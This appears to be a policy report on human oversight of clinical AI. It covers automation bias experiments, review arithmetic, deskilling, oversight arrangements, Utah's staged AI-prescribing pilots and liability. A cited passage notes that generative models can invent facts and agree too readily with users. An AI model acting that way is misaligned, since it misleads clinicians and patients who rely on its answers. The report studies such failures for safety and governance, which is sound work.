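It is hard to measure how many AI errors clinicians catch because there is no agreed definition of an error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used AI models to audit notes from three AI scribes in routine use. Between 28% and 97% of the notes had at least one confirmed error, depending on the standard. Changing only the instructions to the AI reviewers raised the share of suspected errors they confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A hospital that wants to know what share of errors its doctors catch has to choose one definition first, then apply it to both the drafts and the signed notes.

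### Earlier experiments with images

Much of what people now say about automation bias in medicine comes from two 2023 experiments. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The researchers wrote a suggested rating for each image, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The critical review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results.

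| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. As in the trial in Pakistan, this comparison is between good and bad advice, so it does not show how the radiologists would have rated the same images without advice.

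In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure with chest X-rays. The clinicians' baseline accuracy, without AI, was 73.0%. It rose by 2.9 percentage points when they saw predictions from a standard model, and fell by 11.3 points when the predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example towards pneumonia in very old patients.

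Some clinicians also saw an explanation, a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used. The biased model's maps highlighted areas with no bearing on the diagnosis, which should have alerted clinicians to the problem. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the small improvement over seeing the biased predictions alone could easily have been due to chance.

Researchers have since moved from studying heat maps and planted scores to studying language models that give fluent written explanations, and clinicians still defer to wrong answers. The main new finding is that they do so selectively. CORA's users resisted wrong answers far more often than the mammography readers did, and whether they resisted usually depended on whether the evidence looked convincing.

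### When clinicians reject correct advice

Physicians using CORA also often rejected correct advice. In 171 decisions, the physician's first answer was wrong and CORA's was right, but the physician ended with the right answer in only 110. Together with the 48 decisions in which only the physician was right at first, these cases show how the physicians' judgement both helped and harmed the final decisions.

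| First answers | Decisions | Right without CORA | Right after physicians decided | Right if they had always followed CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right | 171 | 0 | 110 | 171 |
| Physician right, CORA wrong | 48 | 48 | 31 | 0 |
| Total | 219 | 48 | 141 | 171 |

The physicians did almost three times as well on these questions as they had alone, but they would have done better still by accepting all of CORA's advice. They rejected wrong advice 31 times and right advice 61 times. They were about equally good at rejecting wrong advice and accepting right advice, with a success rate of 64% to 65% in each. They rejected more right advice than wrong advice because CORA was right in most of the disagreements.

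A sponsor can work out in advance whether review is likely to raise accuracy. Suppose a share *a* of the system's outputs is correct, reviewers fix a share *c* of the wrong ones, and they spoil a share *r* of the correct ones. Review raises accuracy only if

$$(1-a)\,c > a\,r$$

If a system is right 95% of the time and reviewers correct 65% of its errors, their review improves accuracy only if they wrongly change fewer than 3.4% of its correct outputs. If the system is right 99% of the time, the limit is about 0.7%. A confident reviewer can therefore do net harm more easily as the system becomes more accurate.

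This calculation treats every error as equally bad, which is reasonable for an exam but rarely for a ward. After the silent trial, version B of the constructed alert would score 26,400 admissions a year as low risk, and 480 of those patients would deteriorate. Suppose a nurse must approve each reduction in observations, and stops half of the wrong reductions and 5% of the right ones. The nurse would then keep up observations for 240 patients who go on to deteriorate and for 1,296 who don't need them, so the review would add more errors than it prevents. A panel could still want the review, because an unneeded blood pressure check does much less harm than a missed deterioration.

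For version A, the more worrying failure is that a nurse dismisses a correct alert. Four out of five alerts would be false, so a nurse who has learned this from experience has some reason to doubt the next one. If nurses dismissed 10% of the correct alerts, they would miss 72 of the 720 deteriorating patients it had identified.

### AI alone compared with AI and a clinician

A clinician and an AI system together may do worse than one of them alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations. The losses were in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something, such as a piece of writing, tended to show gains.

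People and AI together usually outperformed either alone when the people were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, and most of the AI systems in them were much weaker than current ones, so AI now outperforms people in diagnosis more often than it did then.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 US physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4, alongside their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians gained almost nothing from access to a tool that scored higher on its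 own, so automation bias cannot have been their main problem.

Later trials found larger benefits for doctors, but doctors using AI still did not clearly outperform AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026), a review, describes a trial on decisions about patients' care in which physicians scored higher with GPT-4 but took longer, and did not necessarily outperform GPT-4 alone. In the 2026 trial *From Tool to Teammate*, AI improved diagnosis whether doctors consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but doctors working with AI were not clearly better than AI alone. CORA's users were also no more accurate than CORA alone.

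The widest gap so far between the diagnostic accuracy of AI and physicians appeared in October 2026, when Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system simulates a panel of experts, which decides what to ask the patient, orders tests and revises its ideas as results arrive. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time. General physicians were right in 36% of cases with textbooks and internet search, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%. Microsoft AI announced the results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

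This study is strong evidence that the system is better than a general physician at diagnosing this kind of case. A sponsor could cite it to argue that a doctor should not have the last word, but the study compares AI with physicians working without it, so its figures cannot show whether a physician's review would improve or worsen the AI's diagnosis. Hospitals would also normally send such hard cases to specialists or a team, a criticism that *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) attributes to TechCrunch. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

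Another *Science* study, from April 2026, drew a similar objection. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reported that a model outperformed doctors at diagnosing patients. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey praised the paper but noted that the task was to list possible diagnoses as a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time or manage a patient.

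### What changes a reviewer's performance

Experience gives clinicians some protection against AI errors. Besides the mammography results, the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong outputs more often. They may also benefit most from correct ones. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students became more accurate overall with AI, and the weakest students gained most. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both of these groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so they could tell that it had changed their minds, but apparently not whether it had helped. A hospital may therefore learn little by asking junior staff whether a tool is misleading them.

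Deciding before seeing the AI's output seems to offer clinicians only partial protection from its errors, by giving them an opinion to defend. CORA's users and the experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* all recorded their own judgement first, and some still abandoned a correct one. *From Tool to Teammate* compares the two orders most directly, and found that doctors gained from AI whether they decided before or after seeing its output.

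Explanations are popular with regulators, but the evidence for them is more discouraging than that popularity suggests. An explanation helps clinicians catch a wrong output only if the explanation is visibly bad too. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which heat maps made radiologists defer more quickly to both wrong and right diagnoses, and another study in which even randomly chosen citations raised people's trust in AI answers. For CORA's users, a citation that seemed irrelevant was a useful sign that the answer might be wrong, but one that seemed relevant was weak evidence that the answer was right. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that people defer more as an output becomes harder to verify, and a longer explanation can be more work to check.

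Displaying the AI's uncertainty has worked better, at least in one trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a red, amber or green light and a numerical rating produced by three other language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

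The benefit could be anything from slight to substantial. The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either might account for the benefit. The ratings also came from models that had not made the original error. A system that reports its own confidence might show a green light on a wrong answer, and that could have the same effect as one of CORA's convincing citations.

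In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the experts gave up correct judgements at about the same rate with and without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth under pressure. There were too few cases of experts giving up correct judgements for the planned statistical tests, so the paper could only describe this pattern. A hospital should not conclude that busy staff check as well as others. They may skip the check altogether, which an experiment that requires an answer to every case cannot detect.

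Every physician in the Pakistan trial had 20 hours of training in AI, but this did not prevent errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may still have helped somewhat. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that studies which pair AI with such training may find larger benefits from using AI. Getting more out of a tool and noticing when it is wrong are somewhat different skills, so a sponsor who relies on training should say which one the course teaches.

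### Loss of skill

A reviewer also has to stay good at the task. The best-known evidence that reviewers may lose this skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. Four centres in Poland began using AI to detect polyps in late 2021. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at these centres before and after they began using it.

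Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds* reports that they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795) before AI was introduced. Afterwards, the rate in examinations without AI was 22.4% (145 of 648). HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the fall. In an analysis that also included patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after exposure to AI.

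The study's main weakness is that it was observational. According to Ynetnews, the centres assigned colonoscopies at random to AI or no AI once the system was in place. The later examinations without AI were therefore typical of their period, but the patients may still have differed from those in the earlier period. Patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of an adenoma, so even a modest change in the mix of patients could change the detection rate. The researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other changes during those months could still explain part of the fall.

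The Decoder adds that the research involved only one AI system and highly experienced doctors. Each doctor did an average of only 34 of the later examinations, too few to show reliably whether most doctors got worse or a few did. The study lasted about six months, and a drop that quick may reflect a change in attention, with doctors waiting for a prompt that was not coming, rather than the loss of a skill built over thousands of procedures. Either way, the effect on a patient examined while the software is down would be much the same.

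Other researchers have found the opposite. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's findings a reassuring signal for colonoscopy with AI. Both results may be right, since AI could teach some doctors what to look for while making others less watchful. A panel has enough evidence to take the risk seriously but not enough to tell a sponsor how large it is.

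Loss of skill matters most when the service expects staff to take over if the AI is unavailable. If version B ran for two years and the hospital then switched it off, nurses would return to an observation schedule that newer colleagues might never have used.

### What simulated cases can and cannot show

Almost all of these experiments used written cases, stored images or invented messages. This is the only practical way to find out how people respond to bad advice, because no hospital could ethically give doctors deliberately wrong recommendations about real patients. It also lets researchers work with a known right answer, show everyone the same error and assign people to groups at random. When two-thirds of doctors in such a study miss a dangerous error, a sponsor cannot assume that a qualified reviewer will notice it.

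The rates themselves are much less transferable, partly because errors were so common in the experiments.

| Setting | Outputs that were wrong |
|---|---|
| AI-trained physicians in Pakistan, flawed-advice group | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Mammography readers | 12 of 50 (24%) |
| Drafted replies to patients | 4 of 18 (22%) |
| Version B's low scores after the silent trial (constructed) | 480 of 26,400 (1.8%) |

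Nurses across the constructed hospital would review about 72 low scores a day, of which one or two would be wrong. The paper on the message exercise suggests that its physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, reviewers who see one error in every 55 cases might catch fewer errors than the experiments imply.

Other features of a simulation make reviewers look worse at catching errors than they are. A doctor reading a vignette cannot examine the patient, ask another question or call a colleague, and faces no consequences for guessing. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies have used static text or structured tasks, not a consultation in which information arrives gradually. Real software also makes different errors from those planted in simulations. In the MASAI trial,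 radiologists read real mammograms with working software, and the rate of missed cancers was not substantially higher than with standard reading.

One trial in routine care found no sign of the deference seen in experiments. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, patients used a chatbot before they saw a specialist. The researchers then tried to identify which notes were written by doctors who had the chatbot's help, and did little better than chance. They took this as strong evidence that the doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's assessments. It is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the researchers did not plant errors, so the trial cannot show whether the doctors would have noticed one.

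Under version B, 168 deteriorating patients a year would be on reduced observations if nurses stopped 65% of the wrong reductions, the rate at which CORA's users resisted its wrong answers. The number would be 360 if nurses stopped 25%, the rate among the physicians who read the reply about the child with ketoacidosis. None of the experiments tested nurses approving observation schedules, so neither figure is a forecast.

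## Choosing and designing the oversight arrangement

Clinicians catch only some of an AI system's errors, so a sponsor who promises that "a clinician will review the output" leaves most of the oversight design unfinished. The hospital still has to decide which outputs the clinician will review, whether the review happens before or after the outputs affect the patient, and what the clinician can do about a wrong one.

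### Five ways to oversee a system

One arrangement is to have a person approve every output before it takes effect. For example, a doctor signs each draft from an AI scribe, and a nurse could approve every reduction in observations in version B. This is the natural choice for decisions that could do lasting harm, because the reviewer has a chance to stop each error before it reaches the patient. But it requires that the decision can wait and that reviewers receive few enough outputs to read each one properly.

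In an independent second reading, a person does the whole task without seeing the AI's output, and someone then settles any disagreement. This suits difficult judgements with serious consequences, such as cancer diagnosis. The person still does all the original work, so this arrangement cannot support a proposal that promises to cut workload.

Staff can also review only the exceptions, meaning results that are abnormal or uncertain, while the system handles routine results itself. Version B works this way, since nurses see only the high scores. This saves a great deal of work at high volume. However, any error among the routine results reaches the patient unchecked, so those results must almost always be right, or be harmless when wrong.

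Under live supervision, the system's output takes effect immediately while a person watches and can stop it, as when a nurse watches a pump that adjusts insulin. This arrangement is for decisions that come too fast for a person to approve each one, and it works only if the supervisor can notice a mistake and undo it before it does harm. A nurse can probably do that for one pump, but not for 40 patients monitored on a screen in another building.

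The lightest arrangement is an audit, in which staff check a sample of outputs after they have taken effect. This is rarely soon enough to help the patients in the sample, and it never helps the patients whose outputs go unchecked. The hospital can use an audit to measure how well the system performs and whether it is getting worse, so it is useful alongside any other arrangement. An audit alone is suitable for decisions such as double-booking a clinic slot.

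| Arrangement | Influence and consequence | Speed of the decision | Reversibility | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every output | High influence, serious consequence | Can wait for a person | Hard to reverse | Low enough to read every output |
| Independent second reading | Difficult judgement, serious consequence | Can wait for two opinions | Hard to reverse | Low |
| Exceptions only | High influence, but mild or very rare harm from routine results | Fast or slow | Routine results easy to reverse | High |
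| Live supervision | High influence | Too fast for approval | Reversible before harm occurs | Few patients per supervisor |
| Later audit of a sample | Any influence, mild consequence | Fast or slow | Easy to reverse later | Very high |

The columns can conflict. In version B, the consequence is serious, the decision can wait and nobody can recover a missed reading, all of which favour approving every output. But the volume, about 72 low scores a day, favours lighter oversight. The hospital could start with a single ward, so that nurses have fewer outputs to approve, or drop the reductions altogether. A sponsor will be tempted to choose lighter oversight on the basis of volume alone, because the promised savings depend on it.

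A draft law in Utah would strictly limit which arrangements count as review. The state published it on 24 November 2026 for the 2027 legislative session and has asked for comments. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), "meaningful review" would mean that a licensed provider evaluates the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches that patient, and can change or reject it. The draft excludes checking a sample, checking afterwards, confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete, and letting an output go ahead unless a clinician stops it. A review also would not count if the clinician was too overloaded, too rushed or too poorly informed to assess each output.

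Under that definition, live supervision and later audit do not count as meaningful review, and neither does exceptions-only review for results that nobody sees. Utah would still allow these arrangements, but a system that acts before a clinician reviews its output could operate only under a temporary agreement with the state. Version B would probably need such an agreement.

### How many hours review takes

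On the developer's figures, version A produces 3,840 alerts a year. If a nurse needs 10 minutes to answer each one, the total is

$$3{,}840 \times 10 \div 60 = 640 \text{ hours a year}$$

Answering the alerts would take 640 hours a year, about 40% of a full-time post, assuming 1,600 working hours a year. But alerts come at all hours, and keeping one extra nurse on duty around the clock would take 8,760 hours, or more than five full-time posts. In practice, ward nurses would answer the alerts between other tasks. This would lead to late medicines and unanswered call bells, which do not appear in a budget.

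The alerts would not be evenly spread. The average is 3.5 per eight-hour shift across the hospital, but if they came at random, about one shift in 15 would have seven or more. Night shifts also have fewer nurses to respond to them. A sponsor should therefore show that staff could cope with both an average shift and a busy night.

After the silent trial, the total falls slightly to 600 hours, because there are 3,600 alerts. The number of additional patients found falls much further, from 310 to 160, so the hospital would spend almost four hours of nursing time on each additional patient instead of about two.

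Version B has a harder problem, because careful review uses up the time the system was meant to save. Giving each of the 26,400 low scores the same 10 minutes would take nurses 4,400 hours a year. If one round of observations takes five minutes, the software would have to remove more than two rounds per admission to save any time.

### How many errors remain after review

Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that reviewers correct, and *r* the share of correct outputs that reviewers spoil. After review, the share of outputs that are wrong is

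$$e(1-c) + (1-e)r$$

The first term is the errors that reviewers miss and the second is the errors that they introduce.

Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 drafts and 5% are wrong. Reviewers catch 60% of the errors but spoil 1% of the correct drafts. They correct 30 of the 50 wrong drafts, miss the other 20, and spoil about 10 of the 950 correct ones. About 30 drafts are wrong at the end, a third of them because of the review. Reducing errors by two-fifths is worthwhile, but it is far less than most people would expect if told that "a doctor checks every draft".

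Review reduces the number of errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*r*. This is the condition that applied to the users of CORA, the dermatology system, written in terms of errors instead of correct answers. It can be rearranged to give the lowest error rate at which review is still worthwhile:

$$e > \frac{r}{c+r}$$

For these reviewers, the limit is 0.01 ÷ 0.61, or about 1.6%. If the supplier improved the model until only 1% of drafts were wrong, the same reviewers would introduce more errors than they removed. Whether the hospital should then stop reviewing depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If an error in the AI's draft does ten times as much harm on average as one that a reviewer introduces, the limit drops to about 0.17%, so review is still well worth doing.

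A second reviewer helps less than one might expect and can even increase the number of wrong drafts. If the second reviewer also corrects 60% of the wrong drafts and spoils 1% of the correct ones, the number of wrong drafts falls from 30 to about 22. But the errors the first reviewer missed are likely to be the harder ones. If the second reviewer corrects only 20% of them, the number of wrong drafts rises to about 33, and the hospital has paid for two reviews to get a worse result than it had after one.

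The same arithmetic applies to an exceptions-only arrangement. Suppose the software marks 200 of the 1,000 drafts as uncertain, and these contain 30 of the 50 errors. Reviewers who read only those 200 would correct 18 errors and introduce about two, leaving 34. That is nearly as good as reading everything, with a fifth of the work. If the marks were no better than chance, the 200 drafts would contain only 10 errors, and about 46 would remain after review. The panel therefore needs to know what share of the system's errors are in the outputs it sends for review.

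The sponsor cannot look up *c* and *r* in the literature, because the results of experiments on clinicians varied so much between tasks. Until the hospital has measured both in a pilot, the proposal should give the result calculated using a pessimistic value for each.

### What a reviewer needs

A proposal can truthfully say "human in the loop" while leaving out nearly everything that would make the human useful.

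The hospital needs to name a competent person to review the system's output, because "a clinician will review" may mean whoever is free. If the alert in version A went to a shared ward phone, each nurse might assume that another had answered it. Naming the responsible role for every shift, including who covers breaks, avoids this. The person also has to know the task well enough to recognise a wrong output, and a newly qualified nurse or a temporary doctor may not.

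That person needs information that did not come from the AI, such as the full record behind a summary. In version B, a nurse approving reductions from an office would have only the readings the model had used, perhaps hours old.

A sponsor can easily promise that staff will have time to review the system's outputs. The panel can check this simply by dividing the review hours in the staffing plan by the expected number of outputs. If the plan contains no hours for review, the sponsor has assumed that nurses will make time by doing other work less well.

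Reviewers also need authority to override the system without being penalised for it. A nurse who is allowed to reject an output may still have to write a justification each time, while accepting takes one click. A manager who ranks wards by how often they override the software will also discourage overrides, even if they are permitted.

Some of the penalty for disagreeing with an AI comes from outside the hospital. Nonalgorithmic describes a Brown University study in which 652 adults read a malpractice case about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56.3% sided with the plaintiff, compared with 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had disagreed. A clinician who knows this has a reason to follow the AI even when it looks wrong.

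The hospital can reduce that pressure. When the mock jurors also learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, only 48.8% sided with the plaintiff. In a second study, about 75% sided against a radiologist who read the scan only after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% for one who had also read it beforehand. Hospitals therefore have a legal as well as a clinical reason to record the tool's false alarm rate and to have clinicians form an opinion before they see the output. Both studies used written cases, though, and a real jury would hear far more evidence.

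A reviewer who wants to stop the system needs another way to get its work done. The Victorian Department of Health expects health services to maintain a contingency process in case a clinical AI system fails, performs poorly or has to be withdrawn. If the hospital in version B had cut the shifts that used to cover routine observations, a nurse might reasonably hesitate to switch off the software.

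Finally, reviewers need a way to escalate problems to someone who can change the threshold or suspend the system. Without one, nurses on six wards might each correct the same mistake every night for a month and nobody would see the pattern. Utah's draft law would require hospitals to document, for every AI tool, who may act on its output, when a clinician must review or overrule it, and who is told when it fails.

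The Victorian department also wants health services to watch for signs that staff rely on a system too much. One simple measure is the share of outputs that reviewers change. If 5% of an AI scribe's drafts are wrong and doctors correct only 0.5% of all drafts, they miss at least 90% of the wrong ones. A very low rate of changes is reassuring only if the hospital has other evidence that the drafts are nearly always right.

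### Letting the AI raise an alert but never lower it

Singapore's AIHGle 2.0 guidelines reportedly include an escalate-only rule, under which an AI system may raise an alert's severity but never lower it. If the existing score rates a patient as medium risk and the AI rates them as high, staff respond to the high rating. If the AI rates them as low, the medium rating stands.

In the constructed silent trial, the existing score finds 700 deteriorating patients a year and the AI finds 720, including 560 whom both find. Under the escalate-only rule, staff hear about all 860 patients whom either one finds. If the AI could also lower a rating, its result would always stand, and staff would hear about only 720. These would include 160 patients whom the score misses, but staff would no longer hear about the 140 whom only the score finds.

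Version A follows the rule as long as it runs alongside the existing score, because the alert can only add a nurse's review to a patient's usual care. Version B breaks the rule whenever a low score leads to fewer observations. The sponsor could redesign version B so that the model only adds observations for high-risk patients. That would be much safer but save no nursing hours, so the sponsor would need a different intended benefit.

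The rule limits harm without relying on anyone's vigilance, because a patient with a wrongly low score gets the care they would have had anyway.

Escalation also has drawbacks. The hospital gets false alarms from both systems, and when a single doctor covers several wards at night, moving one patient up the list moves others down. In some settings, a higher severity also leads to an invasive procedure such as a biopsy, so raising it wrongly is a more serious mistake. The rule constrains only the software, so a nurse can still read the absence of an alert as reassurance, as happened with six patients in the constructed pilot. Somebody also has to be able to lower an alert, or the list will grow until staff ignore it. In version A, that would be the nurse who has just examined the patient.

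### Utah's staged prescribing pilots

A hospital can also begin with strict oversight and relax it as evidence accumulates. Utah is testing this approach with AI systems that prescribe medicines.

The state runs the pilots under agreements that suspend particular rules for a limited time. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) said their purpose is to gather data in a controlled setting and report it to the legislature. According to the office's *Regulatory Relief Process*, its staff first review each proposal, then consult external clinical, technical and public health reviewers. The applicant provides a version of the product for the office to try to break with difficult cases and, if the product uses generative AI, a list of the cases the company has already tried.

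In a pilot that began in autumn 2026 and is due to end on 5 October 2027, adults in Utah can use Nolla Health's app to get a first prescription for acne without seeing a doctor. The limits on what the system can prescribe matter as much as the oversight. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) reports that the app offers only topical treatments, does not cover severe acne and can select only from treatment pathways that Nolla has set in advance.

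| Stage | What the AI does | What the physician does |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Drafts a prescription | Approves each one before it goes to the patient |
| Up to the 500th patient | Issues the prescription | Reviews decisions afterwards, every day |
| After that | Issues the prescription | Reviews a sample every week |

The first stage is approval of every output. In the other two, outputs are audited later, daily in the second stage and weekly on a sample in the third. Accounts of the second stage differ slightly, with ASCO AI in Oncology describing it as covering 500 patients rather than running up to the 500th.

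Nolla's contract with the state, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), makes the company fully responsible for monitoring the system. Both parties must agree in writing to any change to the safety protocol. The contract also provides that the state does not endorse the technology.

The state's older pilot, with Doctronic, has run since January 2026 and covers renewals of existing prescriptions. Published accounts differ on whether its review stages are measured in patients or in renewals per drug class. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review the output in real time for the first 250 patients and after the fact for the next 1,000. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that a physician must verify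 the first 250 renewals in each drug class, after which reviewers sample about 10%.

The pilot covers 192 drugs for conditions that include high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. If the stage ended after 250 patients in total, most of them might be taking common blood pressure tablets, and the AI could start renewing antidepressants on its own after physicians had checked hardly any of those renewals. Counting by drug class prevents this. A sponsor who proposes stages should therefore specify what is counted as well as the number.

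In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board recommended suspending the pilot because renewals require a clinical reassessment, but the state refused. Hooper Lundy reports that the Office of AI Policy found the system to be "operating safely at the standard of care" and noted that licensed physicians were overseeing the current phase. *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026) reports that a practitioner was still authorising every request in November, ten months after the pilot started.

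The state's reply was a fair defence of continuing the first phase, but it is weaker evidence for moving to the next. While a practitioner authorises every request, a good safety record reflects the work of both the AI and the practitioner. The state would need to know what the AI proposed before anyone corrected it.

### What evidence should permit each step

Nolla has reported that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's treatment recommendations in real cases. This is encouraging, but a panel would need to know what happened in the other cases. Some disagreements may reflect a reasonable preference for a different cream, but prescribing an acne cream for a rash that is not acne would be more serious. The panel would also want to know whether the clinicians had chosen a treatment before they saw the AI's, since people who see a recommendation first tend to move towards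 it.

Before a service stops approving every output, it should have four kinds of evidence. First, it needs the AI's error rate before correction, with serious errors counted separately. Second, it needs some sign that the reviewers were really checking, for example by having them write their own prescription first for some of the patients. Third, it needs enough cases. Even if physicians found no serious errors in 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. Fourth, it needs to show that a mistake found the next day can be put right. That is plausible for an acne cream, which the patient can stop using, but less so for some renewals. Brian Anderson, who leads the Coalition for Health AI, pointed out to Tanner that a patient's latest laboratory results might mean the medicine needs to change.

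Moving from daily review to a weekly sample needs a different sort of evidence, because reviewers will no longer see most of the wrong prescriptions. The service has to know whether mistakes are discovered in other ways, such as through complaints, reactions to the treatment or a later visit to a doctor. It should also have separate results for groups in which the system may perform worse. Nolla's app uses facial images, so these groups would include people with darker skin, and 500 patients may include too few of them to show whether it performs worse for them.

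Examination results cannot replace any of this. Penn LDI's *AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent*, which also discusses licensing AI to practise, argues that generative models can do very well on test questions and still invent facts, agree too readily with the user or behave unpredictably in real settings. There is also no agreed level of accuracy. Anderson asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% would be good enough for a sepsis algorithm, and answered that nobody knows. A service has to set its own minimum by comparing the system with the care its patients would otherwise get.

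Utah's numbers would be no use to the constructed hospital. Version B scores about 72 admissions a day as low risk, so it would reach its 100th patient in a day and a half and its 500th within a week. About two of the first 100 would deteriorate, but there is a one in six chance that none would, and the hospital would then finish the strictest stage without seeing the error it was worried about. It would do better to end a stage after a set number of deteriorating patients, of whom there would be about nine a week (480 a year). Even then, version B should probably never reach the last stage, because a weekly audit would come too late.

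### Oversight as a way to shift blame

Some critics think the human in these arrangements often serves mainly to take the blame. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the operator nearest to an automated system similarly protects the system and the organisation behind it by taking the blame for a failure, even if the operator had little control over what happened. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, when the autopilot disconnected and abruptly left the pilots to fly an aircraft they did not understand well enough in that state.

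Ben Green similarly argues that government policies requiring human oversight let agencies and suppliers pass responsibility to front-line staff. Version B with a nurse's approval would allow the same, because if a patient died on reduced observations, the record would name the nurse who had clicked "approve".

Removing the nurse would not help, because someone on the ward has to be able to stop a system that is going wrong. A nurse with a formal oversight role also has better grounds for demanding time and information than one without. These are reasons to give people control over the system, but they do not justify blaming those who have none.

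The law can separate the two, as Utah's draft tries to do. The draft presumes that a clinician who acts on an incorrect output met the standard of care if nothing the system showed could reasonably have revealed the error. The presumption does not protect the hospital or the developer, including for how they selected, configured or monitored the system. When a system acts before any clinician reviews its output, whoever controls the system would be open to a malpractice claim, just as a healthcare provider is. Nolla's agreement with the state already bars the company from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm caused by the system's outputs.

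This would answer much of Elish's objection. A patient's lawyer could still overturn the presumption by persuading a jury that a reasonable clinician would have caught the error, and errors look much more obvious after a death. Suppliers might also respond by filling the screen with warnings, which would help them argue that the error was detectable but make it harder for a busy nurse to find the warning that matters.

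Without waiting for legislators, a review panel can ask the sponsor to list the foreseeable ways the system could fail and, beside each one, the person who could prevent it with the information and time they would really have. For version A, a nurse could answer a page promptly, but only the clinical executive could change a threshold that misses too many patients, and only the team that runs the record system could fix blood results that arrive late. If the sponsor of version B can find nobody who could prevent a wrong reduction in observations, the hospital will have to change the design, because writing in the nurse's name will not solve the problem.

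## Writing the oversight plan and the limits of the approval

By the time a panel approves a system, the hospital should have written down an oversight plan and the conditions that limit the approval. Staff change jobs, so within a year or two there may be nobody running the constructed alert who remembers what its sponsor promised.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) provides a template for the plan that separates three kinds of oversight. Real-time overseers correct individual outputs, systemic overseers look for patterns across many cases, and compliance overseers enforce rules and contracts. In the paper's example of AI for head scans, a radiologist overrides a wrong output for one patient, while a clinical lead can suspend the AI for a group of conditions and report the problem to the supplier. If a plan covered only the radiologist, nobody would be responsible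 for noticing when similar mistakes recur. When Gaube and colleagues applied the template to a hiring system, they found that two people with formal oversight duties might each leave the work to the other.

### Named roles

WA Health lists the main roles that a health service should assign. For version A of the constructed alert, the hospital could fill them like this:

| Role in Western Australia's standard | Responsibility | Version A (constructed) |
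|---|---|---|
| AI Accountable Officer | AI strategy and governance across the organisation | Chief medical officer |
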